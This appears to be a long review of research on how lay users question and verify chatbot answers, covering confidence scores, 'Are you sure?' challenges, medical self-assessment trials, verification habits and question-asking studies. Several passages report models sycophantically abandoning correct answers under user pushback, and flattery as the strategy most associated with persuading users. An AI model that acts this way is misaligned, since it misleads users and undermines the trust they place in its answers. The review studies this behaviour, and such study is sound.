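To compute the DeepMind assistant's confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and measured the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. That verdict was right for 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. It was right for 60.5% of the sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed on it, so it was right for about 92% of the rest.

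Agreement is therefore low for about 47% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. This distinguishes right from wrong far better than people did when they questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia's first experiment. But the ratio of the two percentages is 4.7, and with a model this accurate it would have to be about 7 to beat deference. Someone who reversed every verdict with low agreement would reverse more right verdicts than wrong ones.

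Jain and colleagues instead passed those 280 sentences to people and kept the assistant's verdict on the others. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when several unaided people voted on each sentence, and to 91.3% when the voters had the quotations. Practice may explain part of the second gain, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. Still, the experiment is a working example of using doubt about an answer to decide who should check it.

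A lay user would ask two or three times, not fifty, and would have to interpret the replies without help. In a small observational study that Kim's team ran before their main experiment, people became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer and less confident when it changed one. This is sensible, but a model can also give the same wrong answer each time. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people treat disagreement between several responses as a sign of unreliability. None of these experiments measured how many right and wrong answers lay users accept after deliberately asking for a second answer.

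### A challenge

Asking "Are you sure?" also produces a second answer, but the model's input now includes its first answer and a sign that the user doubts it. The model may reconsider, or it may simply give way out of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers have usually measured sycophancy by counting the right answers that a model abandons. A user trying to tell right answers from wrong ones also needs to know how often the model drops a wrong answer.

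*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both with small open models. After the model answered a four-option question, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely, up to a set length, and then chose again. MMLU is the collection of exam questions that Bowman's participants answered, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Model, questions and reply length | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
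|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, long | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU, long | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC, long | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC, long | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

When Qwen3-4B could work through the problem again, it corrected more than three times as many of its wrong MMLU answers as it did in short replies. It initially got 660 of 1,000 questions right, then changed about 90 of those answers to wrong ones and corrected about 147 wrong answers. A challenge is therefore more informative here than in the earlier invented example, where the model's reply hardly depended on whether it was right. If Qwen3-4B keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 66% to at least 75%.

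Lee shows that a challenge raises accuracy exactly when the model corrects wrong answers more than p/(1 − p) times as often as it abandons right ones, where p is its accuracy before the challenge. This is the rule for beating deference in another form. Qwen3-4B easily meets the condition on the science questions, with a ratio of about 14 when it needs 6. OLMo-2 has a ratio of 2.9 and needs 3.3, so its accuracy falls slightly, though the measured drop could be due to chance.

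Other measurements are much less favourable. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that the two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) found that, across eight models from two families, the balance between corrected and abandoned answers improved with size. The two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but at equal rates a model that is initially right 75% of the time still loses three right answers for every one it gains. Differences in how much the models could write before answering again may explain part of the disagreement with Lee.

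In at least one setting, the best current models rarely give up right answers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on statics, the engineering study of forces in structures at rest. The model receives a correct solution from a student who insists it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the solution in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. On problems they had already solved themselves, the proprietary models rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time when pooled. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 25.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon least often, at 1.6%. Because the student's solution was always correct, the test can't show whether models stand firm more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

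The effect of an objection also depends on how the user phrases it, and this varies by model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 short exchanges, comparing each objection with a control in which the user just asked for the answer again. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to the dispute (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points). A model's reaction to one kind of objection barely predicts its reaction to the other.

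Models changed their answers under pressure far more often on questions where their answers already varied between attempts. A change is therefore partly a sign that the model was already uncertain, which a user could also learn by asking again in a new conversation. But some models also changed answers that had been the same on every attempt. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

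A model can also change its answer without improving it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tracks wrong answers after users question them in several ways. On questions that had an answer, Claude kept 57% to 59% of its wrong answers, corrected 12% to 24% and replaced 20% to 29% with new wrong ones.

The tone of the reply can mislead too. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or an apology, yet on MMLU it abandoned only 20% of its right answers. A user who stopped reading at the apology would think the model had changed its answer. All these measurements are of models, so they don't show how lay users interpret it when a model changes its answer or keeps it.

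### Suggestions of what to check

A model can also show people where to look, and Recchia and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects as in the first experiment. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI.

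Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written and marked by priority. One item was to choose the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral into Lojban, a constructed language. The list for that item included looking up the words *klaku* and *krixa*, because GPT-4's answer depended on the first meaning "cry" and the second "scream".

The suggestions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than if they had simply accepted its answers, even after about 16 hours of research per person. A separate group of ten people, who did their own research without seeing anything from the AI, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the other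 groups, while another two scored 50% and 58%. There is no sign that seeing the AI's answers helped, but ten people are too few to show that the answers were useless.

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more for right answers, so they showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The suggestions seem to have reduced this ability, since participants who had them gained as much confidence in wrong answers as the others did, but less in right ones.

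Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. Participants had seen the answer first and expected it to be right, so any page that supported one of its claims may have strengthened their belief in its conclusion. A long answer can contain many true statements and still reach a false conclusion. For example, a Lojban answer could translate every word correctly except the one that the conclusion depends on.

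They offer several reasons why the suggestions failed. Working through a list may have split participants' attention between the list and their own ideas. Twenty minutes of guided reading may not have been enough for such specialised subjects. The suggestions were often poor. Experts judged that only about half of the high-priority questions, and about 40% of all the questions, were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. For every wrong answer, at least one suggestion was useful, but participants had to work out which.

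Incentives may have played a part too. Among the first 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those without. For the remaining 39, the researchers added a $15 bonus for most correct answers and made clear that people could take longer than 20 minutes. The disadvantage then disappeared, though a small effect would have been easy to miss with so few people.

The contrast with the DeepMind experiment suggests that giving people evidence helps them more than giving them directions for finding it. But the tasks were very different, and better directions might have helped more. A model that can't identify the weak points in its answer is also unlikely to write good directions.

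### When people choose among these requests

The preliminary study by Kim's team is the only one of these experiments in which people made such requests themselves. Sixteen people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, asking it whatever they liked. They then went through the same questions again with a list of follow-up requests they could use, such as asking for supporting sources, asking how confident the model was, or telling it that it was wrong and should try again.

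In the first round, participants agreed with 33 of ChatGPT's 34 right answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. After the follow-up requests, they gave the same final answer as before in 44 of the 47 cases. In the other three, they changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and in two of these ChatGPT had given a correct answer the second time. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the error by following the sources. The study is far too small to be conclusive, but its results match the larger experiments' findings about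 which request helps most.

The table ranks the requests by the strength of the evidence that they improve discernment. An asterisk marks requests that no experiment described here has tested separately with lay users.

| Request | Effect on right answers | Effect on wrong answers | Evidence of better discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources or quotations | People accept more | People accept fewer, or no more than before | Fairly good, if the sources are real and people read them |
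| Statement of confidence | Acceptance follows the wording | Acceptance follows the wording | Some, if the wording matches the model's internal confidence; a score shown beside a verdict did not prevent overreliance |
| Second independent answer* | The model usually repeats them | The model repeats them less often | Good for picking answers to check; unknown for lay users' own judgment |
| Challenge* | The model abandons some | The model corrects some | Mixed; depends on the model, the wording and the room to reply |
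| Explanation | People accept more | People usually accept more | Weak, except where the explanation contradicts itself |
| Suggestions of what to check | People gain less confidence in them | No clear change | None; slight signs of harm |

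## Everyday tasks and records of real chatbot use

Someone at home with a bad headache has to decide what to tell the chatbot, what to ask next and which of its suggestions to take seriously, without a carefully worded question or a short list of possible answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

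### Medical self-assessment

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each one or two of ten invented medical cases. Each case described a patient's symptoms, along with details of lifestyle and medical history that might or might not matter. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

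Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before replying), or were in a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Chatbot users had to send at least one message per case but had no upper limit.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the whole case | Mentions one when chatting with a participant | Picks the right course of action when given the whole case |
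|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

With each of the three models, participants named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases. They chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it named one in a little under half of cases.

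Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that names many conditions has an advantage over participants, who named 1.33 on average. But Bean and colleagues scored the control group the same way.

In the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole case, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. At least half of those mentions didn't make it into the participant's final answer, so more right answers were lost after the model gave them than before. In *ChatBench*, the usual problem was that the user never got the right answer from the model.

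Participants chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than they would have by picking at random. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that participants wrote down. The task is close to what a patient has to do with such a list, but it measures discernment only indirectly, because a chatbot that lists several possibilities isn't claiming that all of them are right.

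Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in 9 of those the participant never added more symptoms. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited the model's replies. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

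A few participants also steered the model away from a mistake. One deliberately held back a piece of information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. A right diagnosis is more likely than a wrong one to fit a fact the model hasn't seen, so the hidden fact serves the same purpose as the secret coin toss in an interactive proof. But withholding information also makes the model more likely to get the diagnosis wrong.

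The trial can't isolate the effect of questioning, since no group read a chatbot's answer without being able to reply. Its conversations also date from August to October 2024 and used models far behind the current ones. A better model might ask for the missing symptoms, but higher medical exam scores alone wouldn't show that the problem had gone away. The three models nearly always did better on exam questions about the relevant conditions than participants did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%.

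The researchers also could not have replaced the participants with AI. When they had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did. How often it succeeded on a case was also unrelated to how hard people found that case.

### Puzzles with an assistant that is wrong half the time

Unlike the researchers in the medical trial, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled when the chatbot was wrong. They used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

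In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chat window with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as many questions as they liked. Shaw and Nave measured how often people opened the chat and whether they adopted its answer, but these measures don't show how many people questioned the answer before adopting it.

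People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the assistant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They got 71% of the puzzles right when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone.

The 80% figure is too high an estimate of how often the assistant misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting answer without it. The drop from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it also includes the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

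Here too, people's accuracy does not show how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with the assistant scored about 51%, five points more than people without it, even though the assistant was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way regardless of the assistant's accuracy, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant right 95% of the time, they would score only about 69%, mainly because they would leave the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles. The same people can therefore rely on a chatbot too much when they open it and too little overall.

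People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

Two further experiments added a 30-second limit per puzzle for some participants, and a reward with immediate feedback for others. The table covers only the puzzles where people opened the chat. d′ is calculated from the two percentages.

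| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | −0.1 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 |

The time limit had no reliable effect on how selective people were. In the last row, however, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the comparison group did, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. These participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right.

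Even so, wrong answers did no less damage. People with the reward and feedback scored 64% on puzzles without the assistant and 45.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 19 percentage points. The comparison group lost 12 points, from 42% to 31%. The reward and feedback had made people much better at solving puzzles by themselves, so their scores had further to fall when they listened to a faulty assistant.

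This probably also explains much of their improved discernment. Anyone who stops to work out the price of the ball can see that ten cents is wrong without questioning the chatbot. A lay user with a question about medicine or law usually can't check the answer that way.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who can't judge an answer can still decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still do so when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

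Participants could not question the model. In the first experiment, they could press a button that sent it the question and displayed its brief reply. In the next three, the button showed one of three wrong replies the researchers had saved, and in the last experiment a reply appeared automatically. These experiments therefore show what people do when they can only read an answer.

Without AI, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. With AI available, they declined 6% and 3%. The third experiment also recorded confidence and accuracy. For people without AI, the two roughly matched, as they were 30% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right. People with AI were far too confident, averaging 76% confidence but getting 10% right.

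Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference can't be sensible delegation, since the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on other questions could reasonably expect them to know about films too. When the researchers tried them, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on every question except the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives. The experiments do show that the replies gave people little warning that they were wrong, and that many people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

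In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. These stakes made them ask for advice slightly less often when they had a choice. Among people with AI, the stakes raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. Under the same stakes, people with AI still declined to answer at most 8% of the questions, compared with 21–41% for people without AI.

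Because the AI was almost never right, these experiments can't show whether the money made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only made them warier of all AI advice. They also don't show how often people would decline to answer when using a model that is usually right.

### Whether people learn that a chatbot is unreliable

Shaw and Nave gave people a reward and feedback together, so their result can't show which one helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback. Their participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI model for up to five minutes each. As in consultancy, the researchers told the model which answer to defend. For each participant, the model was right in all, half or none of the first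 four conversations, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much the participant still trusted it.

When people were told the right answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference. People who got no feedback had not learned to distrust the model that was always wrong, even after four conversations in which they could question it freely.

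Trust also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. A user who never learns the right answers gets no such evidence, so long experience with a chatbot may not make them better at judging it.

Another of these experiments compared conversations with on-screen hints that showed only which answer the assistant considered correct. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints. In conversations, arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when people had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. Hints for true answers had no such advantage.

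This study is one of the few controlled comparisons between talking to a model and just seeing its answer, and it suggests that conversation mostly makes people believe the model more. However, the conversations contained arguments and the answer-only hints didn't, so the extra persuasion could have come from the explanations rather than from the questioning. The researchers also found in the transcripts that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, which points to something other than evidence. People whose questionnaire answers showed that they enjoy thinking hard about problems were the best at resisting persuasion.

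### A conversational tone

Two experiments varied the chatbot's manner and gave people a way to check what it said. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the first for Pennsylvania State University. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. Participants couldn't write their own questions. Each sent one prompt from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

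People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a button to check whether evidence supported the reply, and some had to press it before continuing. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, which nearly half did when it was optional.

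Because all the information was false, this experiment also can't show whether people were better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything. Those who chose to question the chatbot may already have been more sceptical.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, each with several possible answers, and gave them a chatbot that was either warm or neutral in tone. The chatbot displayed the right answer to three of the questions, chosen at random, and a wrong answer to the other three. Participants could talk to the chatbot and look things up anywhere else, including with other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

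People accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones even when they could search the whole web. They agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some people checked everything because they assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw a need to check.

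Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of utterances in information searches contained a claim worth checking. Users cannot check everything, so they have to pick out the doubtful answers, which itself takes discernment. A person who always checks may catch many errors, but most of that effort goes into answers that were right. The participants also had little reason to make the effort, because they earned ten pence for each question they answered, right or wrong.

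People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Consulting another tool resembles getting a second independent answer, but the researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, so another model was not especially likely to repeat them. It might be more likely to repeat a mistake that the first model made by itself. People also chose their own sources, and the more skilled users may have preferred AI.

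Having something to check answers against doesn't settle every question either, because the right answer can change. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname during the experiment but had changed to Guyana by the end of November.

### Asking a follow-up question and accepting the error anyway

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a group of users who questioned a chatbot's answers but still accepted its errors. The researchers recorded every click, scroll and keystroke of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They had inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's replies and measured how many ended up in people's finished work.

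The researchers used a program to group similar sequences of actions, then looked for those that went with more or fewer accepted errors. People who accepted few errors read the task carefully first, worked more independently once they had checked the reply, and often edited text after pasting it. People who accepted many tended to skip the instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over its reply and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted the false information.

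These users' first hesitation was a better guide to whether the answer was right than the conversation that followed. As in the invented "Are you sure?" example, the reply may have reassured them without giving them any new evidence.

These are correlations in a small group, so they don't show that asking questions caused people to accept errors. Those who asked may have found the task harder. The researchers also pushed people towards the chatbot by telling them to use it and making the tasks hard enough that they would need it to finish on time. Still, counting follow-up questions would have been a poor way to identify the careful users.

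### What people say they check

Laboratory tasks may miss habits that people form over months of using a chatbot for their own purposes. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people about such habits. Two thirds of them used chatbots daily.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I often ask the chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer | 75% |
| I feel comfortable telling the chatbot when it is wrong | 74% |
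| I double-check chatbot information before acting on it | 67% |
| I generally trust the chatbot's answers | 37% |

Of the respondents, 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers and 48% output for work. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything.

This is much more checking than researchers usually observe. Most of Kim's participants never opened a source, and fewer than half of Liao and Sundar's pressed the optional button. Part of the difference may be real, since people have more reason to check information they plan to act on than an answer in a survey. But people also tend to describe their habits favourably. Pyae recruited participants from online technology communities, and about three quarters of them were in computing or engineering, so they probably know more about chatbots' mistakes than most users do.

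The survey also had few questions about whether people challenge a chatbot's reasoning. Asking it to shorten or improve an answer is a follow-up request, but the reply would usually look much the same whether or not the answer was right. Feeling comfortable correcting a chatbot is an attitude, and people can only correct errors they have already noticed. Double-checking is closest to testing an answer, but the survey question didn't distinguish looking for a source elsewhere from asking the chatbot again.

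People who asked chatbots for improvements more often tended to be more satisfied with them (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation between double-checking and satisfaction was much weaker (0.21), and it was no longer statistically significant when Pyae used ranks instead of raw scores. If users judge a habit by how satisfied it leaves them, they have less reason to keep double-checking than to keep asking for improvements. The data can't show whether this happens, because satisfied users may just ask for improvements more often.

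Pyae found no clear link between trusting chatbots and checking them (a correlation of 0.01), whereas Yazan and colleagues found that prior trust was one of the main influences on whether people checked. Pyae compared people's replies to one general statement about trust with their replies to one about checking, while Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened. Shaw and Nave's results also suggest that trust matters, since people with more trust in AI opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The behavioural evidence deserves more weight, but frequent users may check out of habit whether or not they trust the chatbot.

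### What conversation logs leave out

Companies that run chatbots hold records of a vast number of real conversations. The main weakness of surveys is that they rely on people's memory of what they typed, while these records contain the actual text. An analyst can count how often users ask for a source, dispute a claim or ask how the model reached its conclusion. These counts would show whether people tend to ask the kinds of questions that help in experiments, but not whether asking them helped.

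Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and users challenge 100 of the 1,000. If users can tell right from wrong perfectly, they challenge only the 100 wrong answers. If they challenge at random, about 90 of the answers they challenge are right. The log contains 100 challenges either way. An analyst can distinguish the two cases only by knowing which answers were right, and for most real questions nobody has established that.

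Experts could mark a sample of the answers, but the log would still lack much of the information they needed. Bean and colleagues could tell that participants had left out important symptoms only because the researchers had written the cases. A log of a real patient's conversation wouldn't show which symptoms the patient had left out. An expert who read it might judge the chatbot's advice to be sensible for the symptoms described, even though it was wrong for the patient.

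Logs also rarely show what the user decided. A person who stops typing may have accepted the answer, rejected it or gone to see a doctor. Someone who never questions the chatbot may check every claim on another site, and Yazan and colleagues needed a browser extension to see this. In Bean's trial, participants' final answers often left out the relevant condition that the chatbot had suggested, which the researchers knew only because they asked for a final answer.

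People probably ask more about hard questions, so comparing long conversations with short ones has the same problem as the message counts from Bowman's experiment. On topics where it knows the right answer, a company could avoid this problem by prompting a random subset of users to question the model's answer, then asking all users, prompted or not, whether they accept it.

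## How good people are at asking informative questions

When a company prompts users to question a model, the users still have to decide what to ask. Psychologists have studied how well people choose questions, mostly with games in which a computer can score every question. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) used a one-player version of Battleship, and much of the later work builds on it.

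### Inventing questions in Battleship

The board is a grid of 36 tiles that hides a red, a blue and a purple ship. The ships are two to four tiles long, lie horizontally or vertically, and can't overlap. About 1.6 million boards are possible. After some practice rounds, 40 people recruited online saw 18 boards, each with 6 or 12 tiles already uncovered, and typed one question about each board. Each question had to be answerable with a single word, number or coordinate, and people couldn't combine two questions into one. They got no replies, and earned 20 cents for each question that followed the rules, however informative it was. Of the 720 questions they wrote, 605 were clear enough to score.

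Rothe and colleagues turned each question into a short program that works out the answer for any board. They ran the program on every board that matched the uncovered tiles, which gave the probability of each answer and the boards that answer would rule out. From this they calculated the question's expected information gain and its expected savings, which is the number of mistakes the answer should prevent when the player colours in the remaining tiles at the end of the game. An ideal questioner would ask whichever question scores highest.

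The table shows three questions from the game. The last two are for the same board, on which nobody has found the red ship yet.

| Question | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| What is the colour of tile A1? (when the uncovered tiles already show that it must be water) | 0 bits |
| How many tiles is the red ship? | 1.45 bits |
| At what location is the top left part of the red ship? | 4.09 bits |

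The red ship can only be two, three or four tiles long, so asking its length gains at most 1.58 bits. Its top left tile could be in many places, and knowing its location also narrows down the ship's length and direction. A gain of 4.09 bits is about the same as cutting seventeen equally likely possibilities down to one.

People mostly asked the weaker kind of question. The most common one, asked 185 times out of 605, was how many tiles long a particular ship was. Only 47 of the questions were about the location of part of a ship. On all 18 boards, the most common scores were well below the highest. People asked better questions only slightly more often than worse ones (the average correlation between a question's information gain and how often people asked it was 0.16).

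Still, the participants took some care, and only 19 of their questions were useless. Questions about a single tile yielded 0.75 bits of information on average, while more inventive ones yielded 1.26. The average gain fell when the researchers shuffled the questions among the boards at random, so people were adapting their questions to what they saw.

### Recognising a good question

People might ask mediocre questions because they can't think of better ones, or because they can't tell which ones are better. To find out which, Rothe and colleagues showed 45 new people the same boards, each with six questions from the first experiment, and asked them to rank the questions. The average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with information gain. How often people had come up with the same questions in the first experiment had a correlation of about zero with information gain. A third experiment,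 in which 41 people received the answer to their top question and earned money for colouring the tiles correctly, gave nearly the same result as the ranking experiment. *Asking and evaluating natural language questions* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2016), an earlier report of this work, found that the listed question with the highest expected savings was the most popular choice on 16 of the 18 boards.

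The researchers conclude that people recognise good questions much better than they invent them. They think the difficulty is in searching a practically unlimited number of possible questions, so people probably consider a few and settle for one that seems good enough. Poor motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people who ranked questions had no more reason to try hard than people who wrote them.

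The contrast is real, but the method probably exaggerates it. The researchers chose the six questions in each set to differ widely in quality and popularity, which made them easier to rank. They also averaged the rankings of more than 40 people, which cancelled out many individual mistakes. A single person choosing between two fairly good questions would do worse than you would expect from a correlation of 0.89.

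Research on children also shows that recognising a good question is easier than asking one. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri, 2023) summarises studies in which five-year-olds could pick out a good question but not come up with one. Children began to ask good questions at about seven and used efficient strategies by about ten.

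If people find it easier to recognise an informative question than to think of one, a possible remedy is to give them a list to choose from. A chatbot can write such a list in seconds, but the lists GPT-4 wrote for Recchia's participants did not help them.

### New goals, earlier answers and familiar questions

How useful a question is depends on what the person wants to know and what they have already learned. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis tested both with the same boards in *Asking goal-oriented questions and learning from answers* (2019). In one experiment, 40 people ranked questions for a particular goal, such as finding out the size of each ship. They adapted their rankings well to the goal. "Is the purple ship horizontal?" ranked top when the goal was to find each ship's direction and near the bottom when it was to find each ship's size. For 35 of the 40 people, a model that took the goal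 into account predicted their top choices better than one that ignored it.

In the other experiment, another 40 people saw an earlier question and its answer, then ranked possible follow-up questions. They adapted less well here. Taking the earlier answer into account improved the predictions for only 21 of the 40. The researchers estimated that nine people made full use of the answer, seven ignored it and the rest were somewhere in between. The answer was a single word, number or coordinate, and it stayed true. A chatbot's reply usually runs to several paragraphs, any of which may be wrong, so using it to choose the next question should be harder.

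People also base new questions on ones they have seen before. In *Where Questions Come From* (Liquin and Gureckis, 2022), people sorted three kinds of Battleship question and then wrote their own for ten new boards. In one group, 47% of these questions followed a pattern they had just sorted, and in the other, 38% did. Few were exact copies, so people were adapting the patterns to the new boards.

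Each pattern was informative on some of the new boards and much less so on others. One group reused its patterns on 62% of the boards that suited them and 32% of the boards that didn't. The other group reused its patterns about equally often on both kinds of board. Overall, people who had seen the examples first did not ask more informative questions than people who hadn't. There is less evidence than planned, because about half of the responses were off topic or broke the rules, and only 56 of the 107 participants remained in the analysis.

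A chatbot user who has learned to ask for sources may therefore keep asking for them even when no source could settle the question. Examples of good questions will probably help most if they come with an explanation of when to use them.

### Full games, and a comparison with language models

In those experiments, people asked one question per board and never saw the answer. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) studied whole games between two people. In Collaborative Battleship, a captain looks for four ships on a board of 64 tiles, and a spotter who can see the whole board answers the captain's yes-or-no questions. The captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs.

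A yes/no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. One captain gained 0.12 bits by asking whether there was a ship in the bottom left corner, and another gained 0.52 bits by asking whether the orange ship was vertical. The most a question could gain was 0.531 bits instead of 1, because the calculation assumed that one reply in ten would be wrong.

Grand and colleagues also had language models play as captain. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship tiles found, and a perfect game scores 1.

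| Captain | Gain per question (bits) | Useless questions | Questions per game | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| Program that never asks | none | none | 0 | 0.614 |

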